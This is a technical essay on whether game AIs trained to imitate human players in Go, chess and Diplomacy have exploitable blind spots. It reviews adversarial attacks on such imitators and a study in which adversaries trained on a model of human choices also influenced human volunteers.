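DeepMind's AlphaGo began with a policy network trained to imitate human play. According to DeepMind's 2016 paper in *Nature*, the network learned from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs and predicted 57% of their moves. DeepMind then trained a copy by playing it against earlier versions of itself, and the copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. The copy also did much better than the original against an unrelated Go program, so it had become a stronger player in general, and its wins don't show that the original had a particular blind spot.

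Before AlphaGo, the Go programs Crazy Stone and Zen already had networks that imitated people and reached low to middle dan ranks without search, a KataGo developer recalls in the forum thread *KataGo v1.15.x*. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes a newer network that was trained on about 73,000 professional games and predicted 57.8% of moves in later ones. If large, vulnerable rings of stones occur in fewer than one game in 1,000, as David Wu estimated in *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, its training data probably included fewer than 73 games with one.

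KataGo's Human SL (supervised learning) network, released in July 2024, is the most useful imitator for studying blind spots. Given a position, the players' ranks and the date, this single network can predict the moves of amateurs from 20 kyu to 9 dan, or of professionals in any year from 1800 to 2023. KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis* compares its predictions to a top player's "first instinct with no reading" and states that they are less accurate for high dan players, who calculate well.

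No one seems to have published a test of the Human SL network or AlphaGo's first network on ring positions or against an adversary. The programs that Wu tested on rings by hand all learned from self-play. The closest result is Ju and colleagues' ring test of a network trained on amateur games.

Anyone could run a first check on the Human SL network, because both the network and a set of games with rings are public. The experimenter would enter positions with an endangered ring, set the rank to, for example, 5 dan, and see how much probability the network gives to the moves that save the ring. If these moves were obvious to 5-dan players but the network gave the moves almost no probability, it would have a blind spot. A network that passed could still lose to an adversary that found a different kind of ring.

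### Chess imitators and human blunders

Maia is a family of chess networks built on AlphaZero's design but trained on human games. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) trained nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900 on the website Lichess, where the average rating is about 1525. Each version learned from 12 million games and plays without search.

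The tests of the Maia networks used about 500,000 positions per rating band, excluding opening moves and moves made in a rush. Maia matched between 46% and 53% of human moves, and each version did best on players near the rating it had trained on. Versions of the conventional engine Stockfish matched 33% to 41%, and Leela Chess Zero, which learned from self-play, matched at most 46%. Limiting Stockfish's search weakened its play but did not make it especially good at predicting weak players' moves.

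Maia also reproduces some human mistakes. All the programs predicted people's good moves more accurately than their bad ones, but Maia almost always did better than Leela, even on blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues defined blunders as moves that reduced the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. They trained a separate network to predict from the position whether the next human move would be a blunder, and it clearly outperformed simpler methods, so some positions are predictably difficult for people.

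Later networks predict human moves even better. *Maia-2* (2024) describes a single network for all skill levels that accounts for both players' ratings. The network outperformed the original Maia networks at most levels of move quality. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) reports a 25% improvement over Maia with a method that explicitly models players' thinking.

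These comparisons use positions from ordinary human games, where a blind spot would rarely matter. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes a small test in less familiar positions. Maia and Leela played as a team against Stockfish, and each of the team's moves was chosen at random from their two suggestions, so Maia often had to continue from positions that Leela had steered toward. Maia's suggestions still showed most of the human biases that the researchers looked for. But Maia suggested backward moves, which people tend to overlook or avoid, no less often than Leela did.

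This is mild evidence that Maia stays humanlike outside its training data. But the test compared general features of the moves, such as whether they were captures or checks, and used Leela's moves for comparison instead of what people would have played. Stockfish was also choosing strong moves, not searching for positions that Maia handles badly. None of these chess studies reports training an opponent to exploit Maia.

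### Attacks that worked on an imitator and then on people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used the same basic method as the attack on KataGo but also tested their adversaries on people. They trained a small neural network to predict human choices in a task, froze it, and trained an adversary against it by reinforcement learning. They then let the adversary interact with new volunteers.

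In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses between a left and a right square, and some choices earn a reward. The adversary sets in advance which squares will give a reward on each trial. It must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the task, and its goal is to make the person choose one side, the target, as often as possible.

The adversary learned to reward choices of the target side early on. Once the person had settled on that side, it placed the other side's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose that other side. Some people switch back to the target side after an unrewarded try at the other one, so the adversary also placed a reward on the other side right after such a try.

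The network had learned from 484 people who played without an adversary. Against the network, the adversary got the target chosen on 76.4% of trials, and against 157 new volunteers on 70%. Without any influence, the figure would be about 50%. Roughly three quarters of the effect therefore carried over to people:

$$\frac{70 - 50}{76.4 - 50} \approx 0.76$$

If the adversary had exploited an error that only the network makes, the volunteers' choices should have stayed close to 50%. The attack worked because the network had accurately reproduced a human weakness. KataGo's adversary, by contrast, exploited a mistake that even a novice could avoid.

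Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against a standard learning algorithm. It reached 73.4% against that algorithm but only 58.1% against the network that imitated people. The adversary trained against the imitator reached only 55.2% against the algorithm. These results suggest that each attack depended mostly on the particular way its victim made choices.

The gap between 76.4% and 70% might come from errors that only the network makes, or from differences between the two groups of volunteers.

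In the second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could choose only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how the person was doing. People made an average of 11.7 errors over 350 trials when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

The third task was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, a person could invest part of 20 units of money with the adversary, which received three times the amount invested and decided how much to return. An adversary trained to maximize its own earnings returned a lot at first and then much less, and it earned significantly more than a partner that chose at random. Another adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, also succeeded.

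These results show that an imitator can predict human behavior well enough to expose weaknesses that nobody had specified in advance. They are less informative about complex games. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary may push an imitator into situations its data did not cover, where it predicts poorly, and they kept their networks very small partly to avoid this. A Go adversary has far more ways to reach unfamiliar situations than an adversary in their tasks, which offered only two to five options at a time.

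### Errors that prediction scores hide

Prediction accuracy counts all wrong predictions equally. Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda (2023), in *Improving the Human-Likeness of Game AI*, point out that a program with high average accuracy may still play moves no person would consider. They prefer a measure based on the probability the program gives to each move people played.

*Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) illustrates the difference between accuracy and average probability with a position in which eight of ten people choose one move and two choose another. A model that gives these moves probabilities of 80% and 20% and a model that gives them 60% and 40% both have an accuracy of 80%, because both rank the more popular move first. The geometric mean of the probabilities they give to the recorded moves is about 0.61 for the first model and 0.55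 for the second. A single recorded move with a probability near zero lowers this mean a lot.

Hsueh and Ikeda tested the Human SL network on 1,000 online games at each rank from 18 kyu to 9 dan. Its accuracy rose from 40% for 16-kyu players to 56% for 9-dan players. People, especially weaker players, tend to reply close to the opponent's last move, but the network plays farther away. They measured distance by adding the horizontal distance, the vertical distance and the larger of the two, so a neighboring point is at distance 2. By this measure, 16-kyu players played an average of 6.6 from the opponent's last move, while the network played an average of 11.6 away when it chose moves according to its probabilities.

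A likely cause is that the network does not receive the last few positions as input, so it may not be able to tell where the opponent just played. Including recent moves had improved Maia's accuracy by about three percentage points. Hsueh and Ikeda corrected much of the error by raising the probability of nearby moves, and accuracy for 16-kyu players rose from 40% to 47%. They did not test whether an opponent could exploit the error.

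The network's strength also depended greatly on how it chose its moves. Hsueh and Ikeda had it play 200 games against each of three older programs of roughly the rank it was imitating:

| Rank imitated | Opponent | Wins when it always plays the likeliest move | Wins when it samples from its probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 kyu | GNU Go | 82.5% | 28% |
| 3 kyu | Pachi, 3-kyu setting | 97.5% | 38.5% |
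| 2 dan | Pachi, 2-dan setting | 96% | 24.5% |

Always choosing the likeliest move works like a majority vote. If six out of ten players find the winning move, the network plays it every time. Sampling should in theory reproduce the players' actual strength, but it gave weaker results. One reason may be that the network spreads a little probability over very bad moves. If these added up to 1% at every turn, the chance of playing at least one of them in 120 turns would be

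$$1 - 0.99^{120} \approx 70\%$$

A person of that rank might never play them. Slightly favoring the likelier moves brought the results close to 50%, although the best adjustment differed between ranks. Anyone who trains an adversary against this network will therefore have to decide which version counts as the imitator, because the sampled version might lose through random bad moves unrelated to a blind spot.

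### What imitators miss without search

Imitators also tend to be weaker than the strong players they learn from. Jacob and colleagues report that the 1900-rated Maia is hundreds of Elo points weaker than the players it imitates, except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate. In Go, imitators trained on the games of top players had not exceeded a middling expert level. The weakest versions of Maia, by contrast, can outplay the people they learned from, because many of those people's mistakes differ from player to player, and the network avoids them by playing the most common move.

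Strong players find some moves only by calculating ahead, but a network without search has to predict those moves by pattern recognition. Jacob and colleagues tested whether search would help by adding a small search of 50 positions to existing imitators. McIlroy-Young and colleagues had found that search made Maia's predictions worse, but Jacob and colleagues used a setting that kept the search closer to the imitator's own probabilities. Prediction accuracy rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for the 1900-rated Maia and from 57.8% to 58.5% for their professional-level Go network.

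The effect on playing strength was much larger. The imitators with search won more than 85% of their games against the same networks without it, a difference of about 300 Elo points. Without search, the networks must have been making errors that lost games but barely affected their prediction scores. Search also made the predictions more accurate, so the human players avoided at least some of these errors.

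The method, called human-regularized search, balances two goals. It looks for moves with a high estimated value but penalizes departures from what people would play. In the version for games with simultaneous moves, the program's policy π settles at

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

Here τ(a) is the imitator's probability for action a, Q(a) is the action's estimated value, and λ sets how closely the program follows human play. Search in chess and Go makes a similar trade-off with a slightly different penalty.

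Suppose that in a ring position the imitator gives the only saving move a probability of 1%, and λ is 0.1. If the program correctly values the saving move at 1 and all others at 0, the saving move's weight grows by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and its final probability is 99.6%. If the value network wrongly rates the ring as safe and values every move at 1, the probability stays at 1%. Human-regularized search can therefore recover a saving move that the imitator rates as unlikely, but only if the value network recognizes the move's importance or the search reaches the capture.

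KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis + more bugfixes* describes a similar combination, a setting that biases KataGo's search toward the moves of 9-dan players, and calls the result "possibly mildly-superhuman". The Human SL network normally runs alongside KataGo's ordinary self-play network. A successful ring attack on this setting could therefore exploit the self-play network's errors, so it would be poor evidence about imitators.

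### Diplomacy players that learned to exploit an imitator

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They write down their orders and reveal them at the same time, and they usually need one another's support to advance. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained an imitator, which they call the blueprint, on only the moves of players with above-average ratings in 46,148 online games.

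They also built SearchBot, which uses the blueprint to predict what everyone might do, then calculates an approximate equilibrium for the current turn before it moves. It scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people on a Diplomacy website, compared with one seventh (14.3%) for the average player. It ranked 17th among 901 players.

To measure exploitability, Gray and colleagues put one opponent in a game with six copies of a frozen program. They trained an exploiter by reinforcement learning, starting from a copy of the victim's network. SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, which is too slow for millions of training games, so they trained another network to imitate it and attacked this clone. They also invited the first- and second-place finishers of the 2017 world championship to look for weaknesses over 35 games per program.

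| Single opponent | Score against six blueprints | Against six SearchBot clones | Against six SearchBots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained exploiter | At least 54% | At least 42% | Too slow to train |
| Human experts | 22.5% | Not tested | 5.7% |
| SearchBot | 52.7% | Not reported | 14.3% by symmetry |
| Best response for one turn at a time | 69.3% | Not reported | 11.1% |

The exploiter's 54% shows that the blueprint is easy to beat, but SearchBot did almost as well without training against it. The exploiter may therefore have won mostly by playing better. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the blueprint played its most likely orders more consistently in the matches between programs.) The program in the last row knows the blueprint's policy and picks the best reply to it each turn. It scored 17 points more than SearchBot against the blueprint but lost to SearchBot,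 so knowing that policy clearly helped.

The human experts scored far less than the exploiter, which suggests that some of the blueprint's weaknesses are hard for people to find or use in 35 games. We don't know whether people of the blueprint's strength share those weaknesses, because nobody tested the exploiter in a game with six such people. An exploiter might also benefit from facing six identical opponents, whose plans can collide in predictable ways.

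Two of the world's best players could not exploit SearchBot, but an exploiter scored at least 42% against its clone, a network trained to imitate it. Gray and colleagues think SearchBot is almost certainly much harder to exploit than the clone. If so, the clone's weaknesses came largely from imitating without search, as in chess and Go. However, the experts never played the clone, and no exploiter trained against SearchBot, so the experiment cannot show whether the exploiter succeeded because the clone was weaker than SearchBot or because the exploiter was better than the experts at finding weaknesses.

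Jacob and colleagues later applied human-regularized search to Diplomacy. With one setting, their program predicted human moves about as accurately as their imitator while scoring 1.4 times as much against six copies of it. With a weaker pull toward human play, the program scored 32.9% in games with a varied pool of eight programs, compared with 7.9% for the pure imitator. Staying somewhat close to human play helped slightly against that pool. This fits an observation in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) that DORA, a program trained only by self-play, was superhuman in a two-player version of the game but played poorly with other programs in the seven-player game.

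Jacob and colleagues also prove that, in two-player zero-sum games with a single round, their method comes closer to an equilibrium when λ is smaller. The proof assumes correct payoffs, but a program for a large game has to estimate them with a network. They tested their program against existing opponents and did not report training a new opponent to exploit it.

### Best responses to imitators in 2025 and 2026

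*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared programs for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* that were closely matched against each other. Their results differed by 28 points when each played an opponent trained to beat it. Only one such opponent was trained per program, so part of that difference could be due to luck in training. The paper also reports that more accurate imitation did not directly make a program stronger.

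*Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) describes an attacker for programs that learn Connect Four by imitation. The game has about 4 trillion positions, too many to calculate an exact best response, but a solver can work out who should win from any position. When the attacker is in a lost position, it tries to lead the imitator away from the games it learned from, wait for a mistake and then play the winning moves, whereas a perfect player would normally just delay the defeat. The same experiment would be harder in Go, where no solver can establish for certain which unusual moves lose.

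Theory offers reassurance in one case. Bergerault and colleagues prove that a sufficiently accurate imitator plays close to an equilibrium if the expert's strategy is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Human Go players have no such strategy, since the best move depends on how the opponent will respond.

Other attacks change the imitator's input directly. Kalra, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested five imitation methods in *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* and found most of them highly vulnerable, even to disturbances designed against a different method. Like the early attacks on game-playing networks, these attacks do not show that an opponent could cause the same errors through legal moves.
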